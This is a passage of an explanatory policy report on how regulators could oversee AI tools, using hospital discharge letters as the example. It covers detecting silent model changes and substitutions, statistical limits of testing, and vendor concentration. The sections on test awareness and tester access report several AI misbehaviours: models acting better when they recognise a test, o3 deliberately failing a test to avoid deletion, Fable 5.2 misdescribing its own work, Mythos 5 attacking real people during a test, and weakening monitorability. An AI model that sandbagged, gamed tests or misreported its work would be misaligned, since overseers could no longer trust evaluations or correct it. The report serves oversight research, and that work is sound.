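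Different wording does not necessarily mean lower quality, and the distance was only moderately related to accuracy on a programming benchmark. The test was also poor at detecting small changes in precision. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) got much worse results, detecting reduced precision in smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time. It also found that honest services could look different because they ran different software. The test is therefore better at showing that a service needs investigation than at showing wrongdoing.

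### Cheaper alarms

Later methods made constant monitoring affordable. Before a model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it calculates a probability for every possible token. Some services return the highest of these probabilities along with the answer. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team sent the single letter "x", asked for one token, and compared the average log probabilities from one day to the next. The comparison could reveal a single step of extra training. But only 23 per cent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, return the probabilities.

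Chauvin and Lalanne's method needs only text. It searches for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to output either of two tokens, so that a tiny change in the weights makes it output only one of them. The auditor then repeats those prompts and checks whether both tokens still appear.

The table compares the cost of testing one model every hour for a year at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. Accuracy is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

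| Method | Yearly cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | $332 | 0.88 |
| Model equality testing | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log probabilities of one token | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Prompts with evenly split answers | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The last row comes from the later study, which used more models, so small differences between the rows mean little. That study also found a setting for model equality testing that reached 0.88 at $67 a year.

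Both teams found changes in commercial services. The log-probability method flagged 37 suspected changes in 189 endpoints over more than four months. The team asked about some of them, but xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. The text-only method flagged 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, and a public changelog confirmed one. For most of the other suspected changes, nobody outside the companies knows what changed or whether it mattered.

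These alarms check only the start of the answers to a few odd prompts. They would probably not have caught the Claude Code bug in idle sessions or Fable 5's hidden restriction, since neither would affect a new request containing the letter "x". A provider could also recognise the test prompts and answer them differently.

### Resellers and partial substitution

A hospital's supplier may buy access to a model from a reseller, which could send some requests to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of unofficial resellers in which about 46 per cent of endpoints failed an identity check. One of those endpoints was sold as GPT-5 but looked like a small Chinese model.

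IRIS, a test for detecting substituted models, requests random numbers or strings, because each model produces its own patterns when asked for random output. When 30 per cent of requests went to a substitute, and the two models were different enough to tell apart, the test detected the substitution 85 per cent of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7 per cent. Detecting substitution in a smaller share of requests takes many more queries.

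Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, designed a similar test that needs 250 requests and costs less than 5 cents. For some models, even a minor change in settings triggered an alarm when the model was the same. The test's false alarm rate is nominally 5 per cent, so an auditor who ran it every day would get about 18 false alarms a year from a service that never changed. A regulator would have to set a stricter threshold or repeat the test before acting.

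Official services seem safer than third-party ones. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) compared seven routes to the same model and found that the official route matched its reference, while all six third-party routes differed. A list of approved models should therefore also name who may serve each one.

### Can a provider prove which model is running?

All these tests infer a model's identity from its answers. A provider could instead prove which model it is running, most practically with a special chip. The chip calculates a hash of the weights, as election officials do with voting software, and signs it with a secret key. A regulator can then check the signature and compare the hash with that of the approved weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a version that also ties each answer to the system prompt and the user's input.

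This means trusting the chip's maker. It also works only on certain graphics chips, and not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, according to *FlashProve-Next* (2026). That is a serious gap for Claude, which *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains runs on Trainium and Google hardware as well as Nvidia's chips. Proof of the weights would not have exposed the 2025 faults either, because the faults were not in the weights.

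Cryptography offers a stronger guarantee, because a provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that a particular set of weights produced an answer, without revealing the weights. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it examined offered such proofs, because the proofs take far too much computing for the largest models. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, report that such proofs take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. They cut this to milliseconds by checking randomly chosen parts of the calculation. Their security argument relies on different models leaving different traces, so the method may be less effective at detecting a slightly altered copy.

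*FlashProve-Next* describes another difficulty with full proofs. They usually apply to a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers. The real model rounds its numbers differently, so an honest provider will sometimes be unable to prove that a genuine answer came from the model.

A third option is for the verifier to repeat the calculation. This needs the weights, the full input and the random seed, which customers of a closed model never get. A regulator could demand them by law, but it would have to protect some of the most valuable files in the industry from theft. Without one of these forms of proof, a regulator that keeps a list of hosted models has to trust the supplier about which model is running. A verifier can check a performance requirement without identifying the model.

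### Pinned versions and forced retirements

Pinning a version seems to reduce silent updates when the provider keeps to it. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes in 19 OpenAI endpoints, including a dated release of GPT-4o, over a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. Of their 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable. A hospital can rely on open weights for stability only if it runs the model on its own computers or checks the provider's service against the published weights.

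A pinned version lasts only as long as the provider keeps it running. On 29 January 2026, the cloud company Together AI began sending requests for a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, to an entirely different model. It recorded this in its public changelog, but a customer who didn't read it would have kept using the old name but received the new model's answers. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying users after they complained. Under a product list, a forced retirement is harder on hospitals than an ordinary update, because they can't stay on the old version while they wait for somebody to amend the list.

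Freezing a model can also do harm. If a health service had approved GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and insisted on that exact release, its staff would have kept the flattering version after everyone else had lost it. A list that fixed every part of Fable 5 as it was on 9 June 2026 would have kept the classifier that Amazon's researchers bypassed. Users of encryption software face the same conflict over security patches, but a hosted model can change far more often.

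A performance requirement copes better with silent updates overall, because it makes the supplier responsible for the result whichever part has changed, and it doesn't block repairs. But somebody has to know when to test again, and the cheap alarms could help. The log-probability study found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, and the text-only study's 8 in 23 days is equivalent to about 2.4 per endpoint per year. If the discharge-letter tool's model changed that often, each alarm could prompt a new check of about 3,000 letters, one to three times a year. That seems affordable for a national health service, though not for every hospital separately. The service would still need some checks at random times, because a change to a filter or to the hospital's record system might not set off the alarm.

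## Can a regulator verify the behaviour it requires?

The short calculation behind the 3,000-letter audit also shows why a regulator can test for common failures but not for very rare ones.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a tool omits a drug from a fraction p of its letters, and an auditor checks n letters at random. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance that all n letters are complete is (1 − p)^n. The auditor looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

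(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were any higher, the auditor would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing n clean tests. This is what it means to say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 3/n.

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives the 3,000 letters. If the sample contains two omissions, the 3 in the formula rises to about 6.3, so the auditor needs about 6,300 letters to support the same claim.

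The test can also fail good tools. A tool that omits a drug from 1 letter in 2,000 has half the omission rate the rule allows, but it would get through a sample of 3,000 letters without an omission only 22 per cent of the time. A larger sample that allows a couple of omissions would pass more good tools without passing more bad ones.

| True omission rate | Chance of passing with 3,000 letters and no omissions | Chance of passing with 6,300 letters and at most two omissions |
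|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74 per cent | 97 per cent |

The auditor has to choose one of these plans in advance and restrict retakes. A tool slightly over the limit has nearly a 5 per cent chance of passing on each attempt, and a more than 70 per cent chance of passing at least once in 26 attempts.

The rule must also say who carries the burden of proof. If an auditor finds two omissions in 1,000 letters, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 6.3 in 1,000, so neither the maker nor the regulator can show whether the tool complies. A regulator that had to prove a breach with 95 per cent confidence would need to find four omissions.

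If the supplier changes the model every fortnight and the auditor repeats the full test each time, the auditor has to check 78,000 letters a year. At five minutes a letter, that takes 6,500 hours, or about four full-time staff, which a national health service could afford for one tool.

But suppose the rule allowed a rarer and worse mistake, such as a tenfold overdose, in only one letter in a million. The auditor would need to check 3 million letters and find no such mistake, which would take one person about 150 years. If the product were updated every fortnight and rechecked each time, the auditor would need to check 78 million letters a year.

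### The same problem in aircraft and cars

Aviation regulators ran into this limit decades ago. Airliner rules commonly require fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that this requirement is not excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

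Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers would have to run a single copy for more than a million years before they could expect to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still have to wait 114 years.

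Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems. If a system has to give only one answer a day, and a computer can run each test in a tenth of a second, testers could reach the same level in about 16 months. A letter-drafting tool is a bit like this, because it can write thousands of test letters in an afternoon. But Butler and Finelli add that testers must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. With discharge letters, checking is nearly all of the work.

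Littlewood and Strigini modelled an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. The observer should then put the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing at t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should give only even odds on another 1,000. To give even odds on a billion more hours, the observer would have to watch the program run for a billion hours without a failure.

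Anyone who watches a system for a thousand hours and then feels sure it will run for a million without failing must have been nearly as sure before the test began. The same applies to anyone who is confident that an AI model is extremely safe after a few weeks of testing. Their confidence may be justified, but most of it must come from something other than the test.

Repairing faults doesn't make the calculation work either. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix can add a new fault, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Testers will almost never find any one of these faults, but many of them together can matter.

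*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and would have to do so without a death. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Safer cars would need even longer, because they would have fewer fatal accidents to count.

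In 2025, Strigini defended this conclusion for cases where accident-free driving is the only evidence, in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion. Another contributor to the discussion asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. That is a fair objection to the 400-year estimate, but a company can run a fleet that large only after its cars are on sale, when it would be testing them on the public.

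### What Waymo's mileage can and can't show

Ideally, a regulator would count the harm a product causes, and Waymo's robotaxis are the best current example of this. They had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
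|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 per cent |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 per cent |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 per cent |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be luck.

Waymo says, however, that it hasn't driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure was a minimum that assumed no deaths.

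The figures come from the company, though it publishes the data behind them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the sort people report to the police and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles.

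IIHS researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate crash reports and then judge, crash by crash, whether a human driver would have called the police. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. IIHS concluded that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. A health service would have the same problem if hospitals reported drugs missing from the tool's letters but nobody knew how many letters it had written.

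Small samples are just as unreliable after release as before it. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but the result was based on only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the average human rate in the study, drivers would have about two crashes over that distance.

The totals also combine many versions of Waymo's software, because no single version has driven enough for a useful comparison, and they exclude freeways. Both gaps mattered in November 2026, when California banned Waymo from freeways because of how its current software handled closed lanes, which the excellent multi-year average did not measure.

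### Why tests of AI are weaker than the formula assumes

The formula assumes the auditor draws test cases at random from real use, but for some AI risks, users look for the cases where the model fails. They may need only one way round its safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Suppose a model refuses 999 out of 1,000 dangerous requests. An attacker who tries 1,000 differently worded requests has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent. The attacker can also learn from each refusal and tell others which wording worked.

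Honest users cause a milder form of the problem when they use a model for things its testers never tried. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, argue that nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. They think performance requirements suit such models badly because regulators would struggle to monitor and enforce those requirements. They are more hopeful about a model inside a tool for one task, such as taking medical notes, because an expert can foresee most of what people will do with it. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that pre-release tests increasingly fail to reflect how systems behave in real use, according to Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*.

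Even for discharge letters, a good average can hide a high error rate in one group of patients. Suppose 1 patient in 50 is on dialysis, and the tool omits a drug from 1 in 25 of those patients' letters but from nobody else's. The overall rate is 1 in 1,250, which is within the limit, but the rate for dialysis patients is 40 times the limit. To check that the tool meets the limit for them, an auditor would need 3,000 letters about dialysis patients alone. Littlewood and Strigini make the related point that any program's reliability is specific to the setting in which it is used. An error-free sample from a London teaching hospital is therefore weak evidence about a small rural hospital.

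The people who check the letters also make mistakes. If they miss one omission in five, finding none in a sample of 3,000 letters supports only the claim that the tool leaves something out of at most 1 letter in 800. A checker that wrongly flags 1 complete letter in 500 would flag about six in 3,000 letters from a tool that omitted nothing, so someone would have to recheck every flagged letter.

AI can do the marking more cheaply than people, but it too can make mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, used an automated monitor to look for models cheating in its tests. It adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and compared the results with cases people had found by hand. It still treats the amount of cheating detected as a minimum, because the monitor may have missed some.

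Human reviewers can also go wrong when a model misdescribes its own work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) describes skimming some of Claude Fable 5.2's answers that an automated grader had marked as cheating, and at first assuming that the grader had a bug. A closer look showed that the model's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. The grader was right, and the researcher had nearly overruled it because of the model's account.

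Some required behaviours don't have an agreed test. A rule can define a missing drug in a way everyone accepts, but honesty is much harder to define. A false statement may be a lie or an ordinary mistake, and telling them apart requires some idea of what the model had worked out before it answered. One test might count false statements of fact, another might count flattery, and a third might compare a model's account of what it did with what it actually did. A model could do well on one of these and badly on another. A rule that says "the model must be honest 99.9 per cent of the time" therefore has no clear meaning until somebody chooses the test, and even 3,000 passes on a poor test wouldn't show that the model meets the rule.

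### Models that recognise a test

Many of the strongest models now often recognise that they are probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. A bigger sample doesn't correct this, because it only measures the model's behaviour in tests more precisely.

Developers and government testers both treat evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as a problem. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined it with tools that read some of the model's internal state. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from one audit, Anthropic judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and had let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the figure was between 32 and 36 per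 cent for three earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, which is what a regulator would most need to know. The test is still valid if the model notes that it might be in a test and then acts as it would have anyway, but if the model becomes more careful, the test understates the danger by an unknown amount.

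Peralice's experiment gives a rough idea of how large the effect can be. Peralice put models in a situation that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, sometimes adding a line saying this was a benchmark of their behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34 per cent of the time without the line and 7 per cent of the time with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a few days and covered one situation, and peralice calls it tentative. But a regulator whose test was as easy to recognise as a test would have underestimated Fable 5.2's rate about fivefold.

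Volkswagen's cars could also detect when they were being tested, because engineers had written software to do it. A language model may do this without its developer having intended it, so punishing deliberate cheating would not solve the problem.

Testers can try to make tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) built test sessions in April that none of the models they tried could reliably tell from real use. They still list evaluation awareness among the method's limitations, and later models may be better at telling the difference. By December, several of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model were weakening, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that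 some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. A regulator should therefore give a failed test more weight than a passed one.

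The discharge-letter tool mostly avoids this problem because an auditor can check letters the tool wrote for real patients weeks ago, when there was no test for the model to detect. Evaluation awareness matters most for dangers such as help with a weapon, where a regulator can't wait for evidence from real use and must rely on tests alone.

### What access do testers need?

A tester who can only send questions and read answers sees no more of a model than a customer does. Each additional kind of access lets the tester find something that the answers alone might not show.

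| Access | What the tester could learn about the letter tool | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | How often it omits drugs from test letters | Whether real letters are worse |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it noticed the test, or saw a drug and left it out | Anything the model doesn't write down |
| A version without safety filters | What the model does if a filter fails | How often the filter fails in practice |
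| Weights and internal calculations | Signs of test awareness that the model never states | Signals that nobody can yet interpret |
| The maker's records | Failed tests, complaints and the dates of updates | Problems the maker never recorded |

The clearest evidence that auditors find more when they have more access comes from an experiment Anthropic reported in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only question the model and did not find it. Four teams is a very small sample, and the teams may have differed in skill as well as access.

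IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 model found a note saying that models with high scores on a chemistry test would be deleted. It worked out all the right answers and then deliberately failed the test. Someone who saw only the score would have concluded that o3 was bad at chemistry. Anthropic's 43 per cent figure also depended on tools that an outside tester with ordinary access could not have used.

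For an ordinary product, the records may be more useful to a regulator than the model's weights. At Grenfell, for example, the records contained bad fire test results that the panels' maker had kept from the certifier. A hospital regulator could learn more from doctors' complaints about the letter tool than from the billions of numbers in the underlying model.

The access a regulator needs also depends on the stage of oversight. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. An auditor needs the model itself and time to study it. Someone investigating a missing drug needs the stored patient notes, the draft, the doctor's edits and the exact settings used that day, and may be unable to investigate if the supplier has deleted them.

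Several leading developers have given outside testers access to models before release, but Apollo Research (2026), which does such testing, notes that they did so voluntarily. A tester that relies on a developer's goodwill has a reason not to upset that developer. A tester that holds a copy of the weights must also protect it from theft. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapid releases and the rising price of computing are putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate the strongest models.

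### Does approving a product avoid the problem?

A regulator that approves product X, version 4, still needs evidence about what version 4 does. If the health service wants to list only tools that omit a drug from at most 1 letter in 1,000, its approver needs to see 3,000 letters with no omissions, just as an auditor would. If the approver checks fewer, hospitals get a list that is easy to follow but has no more evidence behind it than a behavioural requirement checked on equally few letters. The approver can't test for a one-in-a-million overdose either, and a model that can detect an auditor's tests can also detect the approver's.

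With approval, a single expert body can test a tool once for every hospital and insist on seeing the maker's records and the model's internals. A law could give the same powers to a regulator that enforces a performance requirement.

Keeping a named version unchanged lets evidence about it build up, which is harder to achieve any other way. If hospitals used one fixed version for 100,000 letters a month, after two and a half years they would have 3 million letters, enough to support a claim of one error in a million letters if somebody reliably noticed the errors. If the model changed every fortnight, each version would write fewer than 50,000 letters before it was replaced. But keeping the version fixed would mean that hospitals spent those two and a half years using an ageing model, with whatever faults it had.

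An approver might save time by trusting a maker with a good record. Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for judging such a record. If a maker's last n products all met the standard, and the observer has no other information, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good versions, that is 11/12, so the eleventh has about an 8 per cent chance of falling short. The formula probably overstates an AI maker's chance of success, since it assumes that the new version resembles the old ones and that somebody properly checked all ten.

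When a harm is too rare to test for, either kind of regulator can set a limit on a more common failure with the same causes. In Waymo's figures, serious injuries stand in for deaths, and ordinary dosing errors could similarly stand in for tenfold overdoses. A tool that rarely makes small dosing errors may still have an unusual fault that multiplies a dose by ten, so the regulator would also need to investigate every large error that hospitals report.

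## Which approach makes a market depend on fewer vendors?

Approving products by name is more likely to make a market depend on fewer vendors, because a maker usually has to pay for approval before it can sell anything. The size of the effect depends on what approval costs, and meeting performance requirements has fixed costs too. Having many vendors doesn't guarantee that their products fail independently.

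### How a fixed cost favours large firms

Suppose approval costs the maker of a discharge-letter tool $1 million. A maker with 1,000 hospital customers has to recover $1,000 from each, while one with 10 has to recover $100,000 from each. If the list names exact versions and both makers release four a year, the amounts rise to $4,000 and $400,000 a year. The small maker could release fewer versions, but its customers would then wait longer for improvements and security fixes.

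A developer that gives away an open-weight model earns nothing when a hospital uses it, so it has little reason to pay for approval. A hospital could pay instead, but then every other hospital would benefit for free. A cloud company might offer the model through a service already on the approved list, in which case hospitals would depend on a large vendor to use a free model.

The best evidence on approval and market entry comes from medical devices. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Ariel Stern (2017) found that the first firm to enter a new category of high-risk device waited 7.2 months longer for FDA approval than later entrants. Small firms were less likely to be first. They may have other reasons to avoid new kinds of device, but this fits the idea that delay hurts them more. Waits were shorter once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device, which suggests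 that a regulator can make a list of approved products easier to join by stating clearly what a product must do.

### What federal cloud approval costs

American agencies are supposed to use only cloud services that FedRAMP has authorised, so its marketplace serves as a list of approved products, including AI products. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, asked 13 providers what authorisation had cost them. Its report *Cloud Security* gives estimates from eight, ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. The providers counted different costs. One figure of about $367,000 covered only the outside assessor, while a small business that also counted labour, contractors and changes to its systems reported $3 million.

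Thirteen providers can't represent the whole market, and GAO chose them from firms that had obtained an authorisation. The figures therefore leave out the firms that matter most here, those that gave up because of the cost.

Most providers also needed an agency to sponsor them, and four of the 13, two of them small businesses, had trouble finding one. Agencies wanted to use the services but didn't want to pay to sponsor them. Most agencies that reported costs put sponsorship at between $69,000 and $400,000 per service. A firm with a good product and an interested customer could therefore still fail to get onto the list. In early fiscal year 2023, nine agencies admitted that they were using unauthorised services.

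The White House budget office responded in July 2024 with a memo that, according to GAO, should reduce the burden through automation. FedRAMP then created a faster process called 20x, which measures security outcomes instead of relying on long written descriptions as the old process did. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that the first entry-level certification came more than 17 months after 20x was announced.

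By early November 2026, more than 30 products had some form of 20x certification, most of them from the pilot phase, and nearly 100 more had started the process. The certified AI products included ChatGPT and a government version of Google's Gemini. Perplexity, an AI search company, was the first to complete the full process at the middle security level. At least some younger firms can therefore get on the list, though Perplexity's experience is little evidence of whether firms with much less money can.

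FedRAMP also avoids most of the cost of approving every version, because it authorises a service and lets the models inside it change. Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that GPT-5.6 reached agencies in August 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, which was already authorised. FedRAMP can allow this because it examines how a service protects data. But a health service worried about letters omitting drugs would need to test the new model before letting it write them.

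### Long lists and shared testing

A list can include many vendors if joining it is easy, as with NHS England's self-certified registry of note-taking tools. Even China's register, which requires testing before listing, has hundreds of entries.

Lists also save buyers work. By April 2023, federal agencies had used FedRAMP's 300 authorised services 1,478 times, or about five times per service. Once one agency had done most of the checking for a service, others could reuse that work.

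This helps small buyers most. Checking 3,000 discharge letters at five minutes each takes about 250 hours, whether the hospital is large or small. A small hospital that had to do this for every tool it considered might instead buy from the best-known company. If many hospitals did the same, the market would become concentrated even without a list of approved products.

### The fixed costs of proving performance

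A maker that has to prove its tool's behaviour also has a fixed cost, because an auditor needs 3,000 letters however many the tool writes. If checkers cost $100 an hour, one test costs $25,000. A maker that updates its tool every fortnight and retests it each time would spend $650,000 a year, more than some of GAO's providers spent on authorisation.

A maker that already has many customers can also gather the evidence faster. A tool that writes 100,000 letters a month produces 3,000 in about a day, while a tool that writes 300 a month needs ten months. The smaller maker could run its tool on old patient records instead, but only if a hospital gave it access.

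Meeting requirements can also take staff that small firms don't have. FedRAMP now expects providers to find and fix security weaknesses continuously, and some companies say they lack the resources to fix dangerous flaws within days. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, replied that companies that can't do this should not be allowed to sell to agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). His position is reasonable because an unpatched flaw is just as dangerous in a small company's product as in a large one's, but it will probably leave agencies with fewer vendors.

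Large firms also have an advantage because they can spare people to help write the standards, as several are doing for jailbreaks. These people know the subject well, but they may choose tests that suit their employers' existing products and staff. It is hard to tell how much this affects the final rules.

Much of the cost of entering a market comes from checking products before sale, which a regulator can do under either approach. A maker that certifies its own product can start selling sooner and pay for some of the later testing out of revenue. Approving named products adds the cost of amending the list for each new version, and it shuts out any product that nobody applies to add.

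### What happens if every hospital uses the same tool?

Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to draft discharge letters, and each tool has a 1 in 100 chance of developing a serious fault each month. On average, one hospital a month will be affected, however many tools there are. But the chance that every hospital is affected at once depends heavily on how many tools there are and whether they fail independently.

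| Tools in use | Chance that all 100 hospitals are affected in a given month |
|---|---|
| One tool | 1 in 100 |
| Five tools that fail independently | 1 in 10 billion |
| Five tools, with half of each tool's faults coming from a model they share | About 1 in 200 |

If all 100 hospitals used one tool, a failure would affect all of them about once every eight years. If they were split evenly among five tools that failed independently, this would almost never happen, although a failure would affect 20 hospitals about every 20 months. If the five tools ran on the same model, the risk of a total failure would still be half as high as with one tool. The number of products on an approved list can therefore be misleading, because several may depend on the same model.

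A shared algorithm can also do harm even when it works properly. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that take turns to hire from the same group of applicants. Each can rank the applicants itself or use a common algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next person on the same list, and any mistakes in the list affect its choice too. By ranking the applicants itself, the second firm may find a good one whom the algorithm underrated.

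They showed that each of two firms can be better off using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet if both use it, they can end up with worse employees overall than if both had relied on their own judgement. The effect depends on the firms competing for the same people, so it matters for hiring tools but much less for discharge letters. For letters, the main danger is a fault that affects every hospital at once.

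### Do different vendors' models make different mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
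| Helm | 71 | 60 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42 per cent | 13 per cent |

Models from the same company tended to agree more. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A rule that admits only very accurate models might therefore leave hospitals with models that make similar mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms ranked applicants for the same job and each interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm picked one of the 20 language models at random, about 20 per cent received none. If every firm had used the same model, 75 per cent would have received none, because every firm would have interviewed the same quarter.

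Using different models therefore helped a great deal, but much less than complete independence would have. Some of the agreement is legitimate, because an applicant who is wrong for the job should do badly with every firm.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a more recent test, found even more overlap. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so different models got different questions right, but the majority vote didn't reliably select the correct answer.

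Faulty tests can exaggerate these results. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes one question on which all 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer, and six more on which 36 did. The models agreed because the test was flawed. But these were only seven questions out of more than 12,000, so mistakes this obvious can't explain most of the overlap.

The overlap also makes models less reliable at checking each other. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it overrated the less accurate ones because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. If a health service used one model to check letters written by another, the checker could miss omissions that both models tend to make.

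None of these tests involved discharge letters. Some faults are also much less likely to affect several vendors at once. The server faults that degraded Claude in 2025, for example, would not have affected a tool built on a different company's model. Buying from several vendors protects well against that sort of failure, but less well against mistakes that most models make, such as misreading an unusual abbreviation.

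By default, neither a list of approved products nor a performance requirement stops hospitals from all depending on the same AI model, because both judge one product at a time. A health service would have to ask each supplier which model its tool runs on, and then make sure that its hospitals use more than one model between them.

### When the government withdraws a product

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave customers no time to prepare. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the order for causing disruption and uncertainty after customers had started using the products.

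The products had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on them. Most could presumably go back to what they had used the week before. The organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend computer systems probably lost more, because no general-release product let them search for flaws as freely. Approved American organisations waited two weeks to get Mythos 5 back.

The same order would do far more damage if it applied to a product that people had used for years. If the only approved discharge-letter tool suddenly became unavailable, hospital doctors would have to write every letter themselves, and some younger doctors might have had little practice.

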